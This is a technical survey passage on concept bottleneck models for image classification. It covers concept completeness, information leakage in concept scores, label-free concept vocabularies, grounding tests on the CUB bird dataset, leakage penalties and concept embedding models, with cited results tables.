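A set of concepts is complete if it contains all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this condition as

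$$I(Y; X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C) \approx 0.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits, so $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is the information the input adds about the label once the concepts are known. In the example, identifying one of eight species takes 3 bits, and the two concepts provide 2. If the picture always determines the species, $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is the remaining 1 bit. In the uneven version, the missing information rises to $\frac58 \log_2 5$, or about 1.45 bits, although the accuracy ceiling is the same.

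The amount of missing information therefore doesn't determine the accuracy ceiling, but it limits how low the ceiling can be. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical inequality to show that the best predictor's error is at most half the missing information, $\frac12 H(Y \mid C)$. This puts the lower limit on the ceiling at 50% for the even version, which is exact, and at 73% for the uneven one, which is looser. The paper adds a penalty for label predictors that learned from the encoder's scores and then receive corrected values.

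The ceiling applies to true yes-or-no values. A score such as 0.83 can carry more information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that a concept bottleneck model with an incomplete set of concepts exceeded 90% accuracy because its scores carried information beyond the named concepts.

The usual 112 CUB concepts are complete because, after the majority vote, each species has its own combination. The independent CBM's species error of 24.0% must therefore come mainly from misjudged concepts. Its error rate of 3.4% per concept amounts to about four wrong concepts per picture. But this completeness depends on the vote. When Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) used the crowdworkers' original labels for each picture in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, their best classifier identified only 37.5% of the species.

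### Removing concepts from the bird benchmark

The 112 concepts form 28 groups, such as wing color and size. Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven randomly chosen groups, which contained 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM then reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers reached 73.3%. The pictures therefore contained a lot of useful information that the 22 concepts missed. Across different numbers of concepts, incompleteness reduced the accuracy of independent CBMs more than that of CBMs whose training lets extra information into the scores.

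It also matters which concepts remain. Chen and colleagues rank the concepts by adding one at a time, each time choosing the concept $c_i$ with the highest

$$I(c_i; y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c_j \in S} I(c_i; c_j),$$

where $S$ is the set of concepts already chosen. The first term rewards concepts that say a lot about the species, and the second penalizes overlap with earlier choices. After "red breast", for example, "red chest" adds almost nothing, so the procedure might choose the shape of the beak next. With the top 16 concepts, a sequentially trained model reached 72.09% on CUB, compared with 73.75% for all 112. Most of the 112 concepts are apparently redundant for telling these species apart. Part of the 72% may come from extra information in the scores, though, since the label predictor in sequential training learns from the encoder's outputs and not from true values.

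A ranked list could also reduce the work of intervening, because a person can check the concepts from the top and stop once the prediction is right. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected work grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts $K$, provided that the need to go deeper falls as fast as the list grows from one level to the next. On their bird data, they estimate that this need shrinks by a factor of 0.964 per level, which suggests a much smaller saving. If each level doubles the number of concepts, as in their example of 8, 16 and 32, their formula gives work that grows like $K^{0.95}$, nearly in proportion to the length of the list.

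### Who names and labels the concepts

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottleneck models, separates choosing and defining concepts from detecting them in the data, two tasks that others often merge.

Labeling concepts by hand takes a lot of work. CUB's 312 attributes required about 3.7 million judgments. Expert vocabularies can also have gaps. The knee dataset has 18 clinical features besides the grade, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight because they were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays, which left too few examples for a network to learn them well.

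In 2023, two kinds of CBM reduced this work, as Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, recount. A post-hoc CBM starts from a network that is already trained and computes concept scores from its latent representation. It uses directions learned from a separate set of examples, so nobody has to label the concepts in the main dataset. It can also use text descriptions, with the help of a vision-language model such as CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for images, $E_V$, and one for text, $E_T$, and gives a picture and a fitting description similar vectors. The score for a concept with description $t_j$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

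$$c_j = \cos\big(E_V(x),\, E_T(t_j)\big).$$

A label-free CBM also leaves the choice of concepts to a machine:

1. A language model (GPT-3 in the original version) lists visual features for each class name.
2. CLIP scores every training picture against every feature on the list.
3. The concept layer learns to reproduce these scores from the latent representation of another network.
4. A label predictor with few non-zero weights learns the classes from the concept layer's scores.

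Later methods vary these steps. LaBo skips the third step and uses CLIP's scores directly, so CLIP has to run on every new picture. VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's scores with yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a model that draws a box around whatever in a picture matches a text description.

These methods don't need anyone to label concepts in the pictures, but the vocabulary becomes less reliable. Zhao and colleagues print bird explanations from several CBMs, and the concepts include "distinctive song", which no photograph can show, and "similar to other vireo species", which nearly names the answer.

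### Accuracy gaps in recent comparisons

To measure how much accuracy is lost by predicting through concepts, researchers compare a CBM with a linear classifier that predicts the label directly from the same network's latent representation. Zhao and colleagues did this on 11 datasets with a CLIP network. They also tested their own method, PS-CBM, which shows the language model sample images as well as class names and merges concepts that activate on the same images. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the datasets.

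| Dataset | Linear classifier | Label-free CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM | PS-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 67.4 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| Aircraft models | 42.5 | 36.2 | 40.3 | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 82.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 79.8 | 70.2 | 77.1 | 79.8 | 83.4 |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 72.6 | 67.5 | 72.1 | 65.7 | 74.0 |

The label-free CBM was less accurate than the linear classifier on all 11 datasets, by 0.9 to 9.6 points, and PS-CBM was more accurate on all 11. PS-CBM used 545 concepts per dataset on average, compared with 7,900 for LaBo.

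Some of the accuracy of PS-CBM's concepts may come from the way it labels them. In training, it marks a concept as present only if the picture's class is on that concept's list. Some concepts belong to a single class, so learning one of them is close to learning the class itself. Accuracy rose sharply when Zhao and colleagues allowed each class one concept of its own instead of none.

Tapli and colleagues raise a broader problem with such comparisons. In label-free CBMs and VLG-CBM, the concept layer and the label predictor are both linear, so together they form a single linear classifier on the latent representation. With enough concepts, the model can be accurate with almost any weights in the concept layer. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters and still got more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A small accuracy gap therefore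 doesn't show that a vocabulary is complete. And when VLG-CBM beats the linear classifier on CUB, the improvement must come from its training, because the linear classifier can represent every function that VLG-CBM can.

Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU inside the concept encoder to prevent this collapse. Random strings then gave about 25 points lower accuracy on ImageNet100 than relevant concepts, and the gap between the CBM and the linear classifier became clear. With relevant concepts, the CBM reached 82.3% on ImageNet100 and 33.6% on Places365, a dataset of scenes, while the linear classifier reached 91.3% and 47.3%. Training the label predictor to also imitate the linear classifier's outputs raised the CBM's accuracy to 85.5% on ImageNet100 and 35.4% on Places365.

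The gap depends heavily on the models used. All the figures in the previous paragraph come from one vision-language model, SAIL. When Tapli and colleagues used another, SigLIP, to score the concepts, the CBM's ImageNet100 result rose to 90.1%. When they also switched to a stronger image network, the CBM reached 96.1% and the linear classifier 96.6%.

*AnyBottle* (2026) reports that its concept bottleneck model (CBM), built without manual concept labels, matches or exceeds the accuracy of its black-box teacher on six datasets, using far fewer concepts than earlier methods. On three of the datasets, 27 or fewer concepts are enough to reach 90% of the CBM's full accuracy. One of these, Imagenette, has only ten classes, so it needs fewer concepts than a dataset with 200 bird species would.

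### How good machine-made labels are

High accuracy doesn't require correct concept labels. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) gave several vision-language models the vocabulary of an existing dataset and compared the models' labels with the dataset's own. Each cell below gives precision (the share of a model's labels that are correct), then recall (the share of the true labels it finds), both averaged over concepts.

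| Labels from | Shapes3D (computer-generated objects) | CelebA (celebrity faces) | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 and 0.30 | 0.58 and 0.65 | 0.53 and 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 and 0.64 | 0.56 and 0.54 | 0.97 and 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.69 and 0.67 | 0.92 and 0.66 |

Grounding DINO labeled the birds well, but no model did well on Shapes3D, where the concepts are basic colors and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that its artificial pictures differ too much from the models' training data. They didn't test the largest vision-language models, which might label more accurately but would cost more to run.

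They also trained CBMs on the machine-made labels and compared them with an ordinary CBM trained on the dataset's own labels. On CUB, the label-free CBM predicted species almost as well (an F1 score of 0.68 against 0.69), but its concept accuracy was much lower (0.25 against 0.91). On CelebA, where the task was to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes, it predicted the label better (0.99 against 0.95), but its concept accuracy was again lower (0.41 against 0.75). Concept accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve. Guessing normally gives 0.5, so values as low as 0.25 are hard to interpret, and the ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the absolute numbers.

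Better concepts didn't guarantee better predictions either. On CUB, VLG-CBM's concepts were much more accurate (0.79) than the label-free CBM's, but it predicted the species less well (0.60).

In Debole and colleagues' tests, CBMs with machine-made labels predicted bird species less accurately than the original publications report. LaBo's F1 score was only 0.27, while its developers had reported an accuracy of 81%. One reason is that LaBo, unlike the other CBMs in the test, had no image network trained on birds. Another is probably that Debole and colleagues limited the vocabulary to the 112 expert concepts, while the original evaluations used up to ten thousand. They suspect that a longer list retains more information about the label, but nobody can check ten thousand scores for a single photograph.

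## When concept scores carry more than the concept they name

Even a single concept score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose four bird species are equally common. Species A and B have red wings, while C and D don't. A concept bottleneck model gives "red wing" a score of 0.9 for every picture of A, 0.8 for every picture of B, and 0.1 for every picture of C or D. Both 0.9 and 0.8 mean "red wing", so anyone who checks the scores against the pictures will find them all correct. But a label predictor can tell A from B with a threshold at 0.85. If the predictor were given only whether the wings are red, it could identify the species at most 50% of the time, but with these scores it can reach 75%.

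Researchers call this extra information "leakage". Task leakage is information about the label, as in this example. A score can also leak information about other concepts. If A has a long beak and B a short one, the "red wing" score also reveals the beak length of any red-winged bird.

Joint training rewards task leakage. With the usual concept loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer), lowering B's score from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the loss on its pictures by only 0.12. A label predictor that can't tell A from B has an average loss of at least 0.69 on these two species, but it can bring that loss close to zero by using the difference in scores. A higher weight $\lambda$ on the concepts weakens this incentive, but scores of 0.99 and 0.98 would also separate the species and would raise the concept loss even less.

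Leakage can occur in sequential as well as joint training. In sequential training, the encoder is trained without the species labels, but if B's wings are a duller red, it may give them a lower "red wing" score. The label predictor can then learn that a lower score means B.

Correcting a score can then make the prediction wrong. If a person looks at a picture of B, confirms that the wing is red and raises the score from 0.8 to 1, the prediction changes from B to A, even though the correction is accurate. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumor's grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the concept scores may come to encode it. A doctor who corrects the grade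 could then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure task leakage by comparing the predicted score $\hat C_i$ with the true concept $C_i$:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat C_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\right).$$

Identifying one of the four species takes 2 bits. The true concept provides 1 bit and the leaky score provides 1.5, so the measure is (1.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.25. A second measure, ICL, compares how much information two predicted concept scores share with how much the true values share.

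Ordinary accuracy figures can miss leakage completely. On one artificial dataset, Parisini and colleagues compared a CBM that passes probabilities to its label predictor with one that passes unbounded scores. The two models had nearly the same concept accuracy (99.3% and 99.5%) and label accuracy (99.0% and 99.1%). The researchers then replaced every predicted concept with its true value and compared both models with a label predictor trained on true values. The model using probabilities matched that predictor, while the one using unbounded scores was 30 points worse.

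The two leakage measures track this kind of failure. Across CBMs trained with different settings on the CUB bird pictures, the accuracy lost under full correction correlated with task leakage at 0.72 and with leakage between concepts at 0.67. On pictures of skin lesions, the correlations were only 0.49 and 0.41. Giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage, but leakage leveled off above zero.

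Low task leakage doesn't prove that a model's predictions depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based variant. The variant's leakage is low because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concept scores.

An obvious remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts are unrelated to the label. The model still classified accurately with graded scores, which must be due to leakage, but its accuracy fell to about 0.5 with rounded scores, as expected when the concepts are uninformative. Rounding would also fix the example with the four species, because 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1. It can't fix a model that predicts the species first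 and then marks all the concepts typical of that species as present.

### Concepts made of random letters

The random strings that Tapli and colleagues used as concepts worked because both the concept layer and the label predictor were linear. Terms from Roman law worked too. If $W_c$ and $W_f$ are the weight matrices of the two layers and $h$ is the latent representation, then, leaving out constants,

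$$s = W_f(W_c h) = (W_f W_c)h = Wh,$$

so the two matrices merge into one.

In the two-number representation from earlier, $z_1$ is redness, $z_2$ is beak length, and the species' score is $3z_1 + z_2$. Suppose we define two concepts, "qlorv" as $z_1 + z_2$ and "tezmi" as $z_1 - z_2$. A label predictor that gives "qlorv" a weight of 2 and "tezmi" a weight of 1 recovers the species' score exactly, because $2(z_1+z_2) + (z_1-z_2) = 3z_1 + z_2$. For a bird with $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 0$, the explanation would be that "qlorv" added 4 and "tezmi" added 2.

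Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, work out when such a replacement succeeds. Let $h$ have $d$ dimensions, let the concept layer have $k$ concepts with random weights, and let $w$ be the weights of any linear classifier on $h$. The expected squared error of the best imitation of that classifier is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{for } k < d,$$

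and zero for $k \ge d$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of $h$ in any direction. If $h$ varies equally in all directions, 256 random concepts on a 1,024-dimensional representation miss at most three quarters of the variance in the classifier's score. With 1,024 concepts they miss nothing.

The linear concept layer in such a model can still detect red wings correctly and pass the result on. But the model's accuracy is not evidence that it does, because the model would be just as accurate if the concept scores were meaningless.

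The argument also assumes that the label predictor may use all the concepts. If each class may use only one, neither "qlorv" nor "tezmi" is enough to compute $3z_1 + z_2$. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\mathrm{NEC}(W_f) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{(W_f)_{ij} \neq 0\},$$

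where $L$ is the number of classes. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which is few enough for a person to check. The table gives accuracy in percent. The second column averages over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and the last three columns are for an NEC of 5.

| Network and dataset | Random concepts, average | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 39.6 | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
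| CLIP, CUB | 40.1 | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 62.0 | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-18, CUB | 73.4 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

In the first three rows, a small NEC separates real concepts from random ones. In the last row, random concepts beat the label-free CBM by 15 points, probably because this ResNet-18 had already learned to separate the same bird species, so a few random weighted sums of its representation can still identify a bird. Limiting the number of concepts therefore works only if the representation doesn't already separate the classes.

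A small NEC does at least make short explanations more faithful to the model. Many systems show the user only the five largest contributions. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class and measured how many predictions on CUB changed. The share was 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which was trained at an NEC of 5, 49% for the label-free CBM, and 81% for LaBo. A list of five concepts therefore leaves out much of what determines the predictions of the label-free CBM and LaBo.

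Even a few concepts per class can leak class information if their labels depend on the class. VLG-CBM runs its object detector only on the concepts that the language model listed for the picture's class, so a concept listed for only one species is never marked present in another, even when it's plainly visible. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), which uses a generalized version of NEC, reports that leakage persists for this reason.

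Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU inside the concept encoder, which stops the two matrices from merging but only partly solves the problem. Random strings still give an accuracy of a little under 60% on ImageNet100, compared with 1% for guessing.

The training targets suggest why. The encoder learns to reproduce the scores of a vision-language model, and apart from a fixed rescaling these are themselves weighted sums of that model's image vector, $c = T\,E_V(x)$, where each row of $T$ is the text vector of one concept. If the encoder reproduces them well,

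$$W_f\,c = (W_f T)\,E_V(x),$$

so the label predictor is again a linear classifier, this time on the vision-language model's representation. The ReLU makes accuracy depend more on the vocabulary, but it can't guarantee that a meaningless vocabulary fails. It also costs about 6 points of accuracy with relevant concepts. Training the label predictor to imitate a linear classifier recovers more than half of this loss, but Tapli and colleagues say that the resulting models still need checking for leakage.

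They also suggest testing a vocabulary before any training. For each picture, they take the 100 highest concept scores from the vision-language model, turn them into shares that add up to one, and compute the entropy. A low entropy (the maximum is 4.61) means that a few concepts stand out. With the model SAIL on ImageNet100, the entropy is 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP on the bird pictures, however, it is 4.42 for Roman law and 4.46 for the birds' own attributes, so the test ranks the wrong vocabulary higher.

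### What the bird scores respond to

A concept score is grounded if it responds to the evidence a person would look at to judge that concept, so a "white belly" score should depend on the belly. Saralajew and colleagues tested this on CUB, starting with the labels.

Most CBMs learn from species-level labels, which agree with the crowdworkers' labels for individual pictures on only about 82% of picture-concept pairs, or about 84% counting only labels the workers were certain of. Some of the disagreement comes from parts hidden in a picture, and some from differences within a species, such as those between males and females. An encoder that judged each picture exactly as the crowdworkers did would therefore get a concept accuracy of about 82%. The reported accuracy of CBMs is around 95%, which they can reach only by predicting what is typical of the species, including concepts that the picture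 doesn't show.

The species accuracies also suggest that concept scores may carry more than the concepts they name. The crowdworkers' labels support only about 37% accuracy, as the previous section reported, while published models exceed 70%. To find the source of the difference, Saralajew and colleagues trained encoders on the concepts alone, froze them, and fitted a weighted sum that predicts the species from the concept scores. They varied how much of the picture each encoder feature could cover, from a small square patch in BagNet to most or all of the picture in ResNet-50.

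| Area covered by each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores seems to come from the bird as a whole. A 33-pixel patch can show the color of a wing but not the overall shape and pose that identify the species. Rounding the ResNet-50 scores to yes or no made no difference (72.6%), because the combination of concepts switched on is enough to identify the species.

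Some of the drop occurs because small patches make real concepts harder to detect, not because of leakage. A pattern that spreads over a whole wing, for example, doesn't fit into 9 pixels. Saralajew and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the network may change more than the patch size.

The researchers also call 37% the center of a reference band and warn against treating it as a ceiling. The crowdworkers sometimes marked parts that weren't visible, and yes-or-no labels discard details, such as a beak's exact length, that a model with grounded concepts could use. An accuracy above 70% is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove that the model's concepts are ungrounded.

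Joint training shows more directly how the species labels influence the concept scores. With 33-pixel patches, adding the species loss raised the accuracy of species predictions based on the scores from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Another path for information is the length of the latent representation. A linear concept score is

$$w_i^\top h = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_i,$$

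so a longer $h$ pushes many scores away from zero at once. In an ordinary CBM, the two lengths explained 99.7% of the variance in the scores, and the angle $\theta_i$, which measures how well the picture matches the concept, explained 0.3%. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy only went from 82.8% to 81.6%.

The model scores each concept by its best-matching patch, and the patches are small, so we can see where each score comes from. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether this patch lay near the right part of the bird. In the model trained on species-level labels, it did for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. This makes sense because every picture of a species has the same labels, so the best patch for predicting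 "white belly" is whichever one best identifies the species, usually the head.

Better labels reduce the problem but don't solve it for small parts. With the crowdworkers' labels for each picture, the patch was in the right place for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts, but only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts.

Blurring parts of the bird led to the same conclusion. In the model with species-level labels, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76 on average, but blurring any other part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.14. In a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a vector as well as a score, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Someone looking only at the scores could not have told why the prediction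 changed.

Poor grounding should also make corrections unreliable. If the "white belly" score tracks the head, the label predictor has learned to use that score as evidence about the head. When a person looks at the belly and corrects the score, the predictor still uses the new value as evidence about the head. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections directly.

### Penalizing the extra information

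The usual concept loss requires that each score be enough to predict its concept. It doesn't require that the score contain nothing else. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the second requirement. If $Z_j$ is the score for concept $C_j$ before its conversion to a probability, their minimal CBM maximizes

$$I(Z;Y) + \beta\sum_j I(Z_j;C_j) - \gamma\sum_j I(Z_j;X\mid C_j).$$

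The first term rewards predicting the label and the second rewards predicting the concepts. The third penalizes any information a score carries about the input beyond the concept's true value.

The penalty pulls each score toward a fixed target, which is +3 if a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 if it is absent. It equals half the squared distance to that target. In the example with the four species, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to scores of 2.2 and 1.4, with penalties of 0.32 and 1.30. Both penalties are zero only when both scores are 3, and then the scores no longer distinguish A from B. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, which blurs small differences. A person corrects a concept by entering its target value.

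To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images out of the list of concepts. They estimated what percentage of the uncertainty about these properties the scores removed, beyond what the listed concepts already revealed. The table shows this percentage for an ordinary CBM and for the model with the strongest penalty they tried.

| Dataset | Withheld information: ordinary | Withheld information: penalized | Label accuracy: ordinary | Label accuracy: penalized |
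|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (computer-generated objects) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

In the first two datasets, the task is to name an object's shape, and the listed concepts contain little information about it. The ordinary CBM still got nearly everything right, so almost all of its accuracy came from leakage. When the concepts are incomplete, removing leakage has to reduce accuracy, which is why Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth keeping. The penalty hardly changed concept accuracy (from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB), so it didn't work by destroying the concepts.

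On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed almost none of the withheld information. Almudévar and colleagues say that complete removal remains hard on highly varied images. Their measure also misses leaks of anything other than the withheld properties, which on Shapes3D were the colors of the floor and wall. With the weakest penalty, the scores contained only 2.5% of that color information, but the model still named every shape correctly because the scores were leaking the shape.

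Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use a similar-looking objective but report that it usually raises accuracy. With $C$ now standing for the predicted concepts and $Z$ for the latent representation they come from, they maximize

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C).$$

On CUB, the task accuracy of a jointly trained CBM with graded scores rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and its concept accuracy rose from 95.6% to 96.1%. On aPY, another dataset of everyday objects and animals, the same kind of model's task accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a network without concepts. On AwA2, the changes were small and went in both directions.

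Galliamov and colleagues attribute the gains to selective compression. They think ordinary CBMs discard too much, including information that would help predict the label, whereas their objective rewards keeping that information. They also derive a tighter bound on the error for new cases, provided $\beta$ is small enough. Their measurements fit the compression explanation, since some ordinary CBMs retained less information about the input than the penalized versions.

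But an objective that rewards information about the label can also reward task leakage. In the example with the four species, the leaky "red wing" score contains 1.5 bits about the picture, all of them useful for naming the species, while the true concept contains 1. Leaking adds half a bit to both $I(C;Y)$ and $I(X;C)$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Galliamov and colleagues use, these two terms together favor the leaky score by a quarter of a bit. Almudévar and colleagues' objective does not favor the leaky score once $\gamma$ is large, because its penalty applies only to information beyond the concept.

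Galliamov and colleagues report less leakage. One of their measures, the oracle impurity score, fell from 4.7 to 2.0 for the CBM on CUB. However, this score measures information about other concepts, not about the label, and Parisini and colleagues found that it's well above zero even for models with rounded concept scores, which have no leakage by design. The tests with corrected concepts are better evidence. Averaged over different numbers of corrections, accuracy on CUB was 54.4% for the ordinary CBM and 65.6% for the penalized one. When the researchers replaced 64 of the concepts with random ones, the averages fell to 32.1% and 30.5%, so the penalized model depends on meaningful concepts at least as much as the ordinary one does.

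The two sets of results are compatible. Galliamov and colleagues used the full CUB vocabulary, which can identify every species, so removing leakage needn't reduce accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues, by contrast, withheld more than half of the concept groups.

### Counting how many active concepts are correct

The Clarity score tests whether the concepts behind a prediction are actually in the picture. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, define it as the harmonic mean of three quantities:

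$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{A}}.$$

Sparsity $S$ is the share of concepts that are inactive for a picture, precision $P$ is the share of active concepts that the picture's annotator marked as present, and $A$ is label accuracy. A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest term, so high accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts.

Panousis and Marcos compared concept scores from CLIP with scores from a predictor trained on human labels. In both cases, the model also learns switches that turn each concept on or off for a given picture. The table shows two ways of learning the switches, on CUB with all 312 attributes.

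| Source of scores | Type of switch | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | $\ell_0$ | 76.6% | 0.838 | 0.148 | 0.32 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 69.7% | 0.955 | 0.196 | 0.40 |
| Trained predictor | $\ell_0$ | 73.5% | 0.821 | 0.331 | 0.54 |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 69.6% | 0.962 | 0.527 | 0.69 |

The most accurate model activates about 50 concepts per picture, and only about seven of them match the annotations. The two birds in Panousis and Marcos's examples have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so choosing concepts at random would give a precision of about 0.09. CLIP's concepts are only slightly more precise than that, yet they support the highest accuracy in the table. The model in the last row activates about 12 concepts, and six of them match.

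Ordinary concept accuracy shows little of this difference because most attributes are absent from any one picture, and each absent concept a model leaves off counts as correct. The two Bernoulli models have concept accuracies of 87.2% and 90.1%, although one is far more precise than the other.

In one study, 50 participants saw the active concepts for 30 pictures and judged from these whether the model had classified each picture correctly. Their average trust in a model correlated at 0.97 with its Clarity and 0.94 with its precision. The small difference between these correlations probably doesn't mean much. Label accuracy alone had a slightly negative relationship to trust.

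Clarity requires labels for individual images, which few datasets have and which are noisy on CUB. It also misses the kind of leakage shown in the four-species example. The "red wing" concept is active and correct for both A and B, so precision is perfect, but the label predictor still receives 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other.

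## Concept vectors and side channels that recover accuracy

Removing leakage lowers accuracy when concepts are incomplete, so some designers deliberately give the extra information its own part of the representation. They either attach a vector to each concept or add unnamed numbers next to the concept scores.

### A "true" and a "false" vector for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced concept vectors in *Concept Embedding Models*. A concept embedding model (CEM) works in four steps:

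1. A deep network computes a latent representation $h$ of the picture.
2. For each concept $i$, two small layers turn $h$ into two vectors of $m$ numbers each, a "true" vector $v_i^+$ and a "false" vector $v_i^-$.
3. A scoring function reads both vectors and outputs the probability $p_i$ that the concept is present.
4. The model mixes the vectors, $v_i = p_i v_i^+ + (1-p_i)\,v_i^-$, and passes the mixtures for all the concepts to a linear label predictor.

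On the CUB bird pictures, the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers, from 112 concepts with a 16-number vector each. The explanation shown to the user is the 112 probabilities.

Both vectors depend on the picture, so they can distinguish birds that share a concept. Suppose again that species A and B have red wings. Let the "true" vector for "red wing" be (1, 1) for pictures of A and (1, −1) for pictures of B, and let the "false" vector be (−1, 0) for both. If a picture of B gets a probability of 0.8, the mixture is

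$$0.8\,(1, -1) + 0.2\,(-1, 0) = (0.6, -0.8).$$

The first number encodes that the wing is red, and the second encodes that the bird is B. When a person confirms the red wing and sets the probability to 1, the mixture becomes (1, −1), which still identifies the bird as B. With a single leaky score, the same correction turned B into A, but here it selects one of two vectors and leaves the extra information in that vector unchanged.

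To prepare the label predictor for such corrections, training replaces each concept's $p_i$ with the concept's true value with probability 0.25. When it does, the label loss adjusts only the vector that matches that value. CEMs trained without these random interventions respond much less to corrections.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

A hybrid CBM keeps the ordinary concept scores and adds unnamed activations $z_j$, which training can use for anything that helps predict the label:

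$$s = b + \sum_i w_i p_i + \sum_j u_j z_j.$$

A residual model predicts from the concepts first and then adds a term computed directly from the input. In both designs, the added part is a side channel, a path that carries unnamed information to the label predictor without going through the concepts. Steerling-8B, a language model trained to be interpretable, also has a residual path.

The appendix to *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) compares these designs with CBMs that use rounded or graded scores and with a network trained without concepts. The hybrid CBM's bottleneck has as many numbers as the CEM's. The table gives label accuracy in percent.

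| Task | No concepts | Rounded scores | Graded scores | Hybrid | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

XOR has the same structure as the lamp with two switches. Its two concepts determine the label completely, but a linear label predictor can't combine them. The vectors solve the task because the non-linear encoder can compute the combination and store it in them. So part of the accuracy they recover comes from the encoder doing computation that the linear label predictor can't. A more flexible label predictor could have done this computation without any unnamed information.

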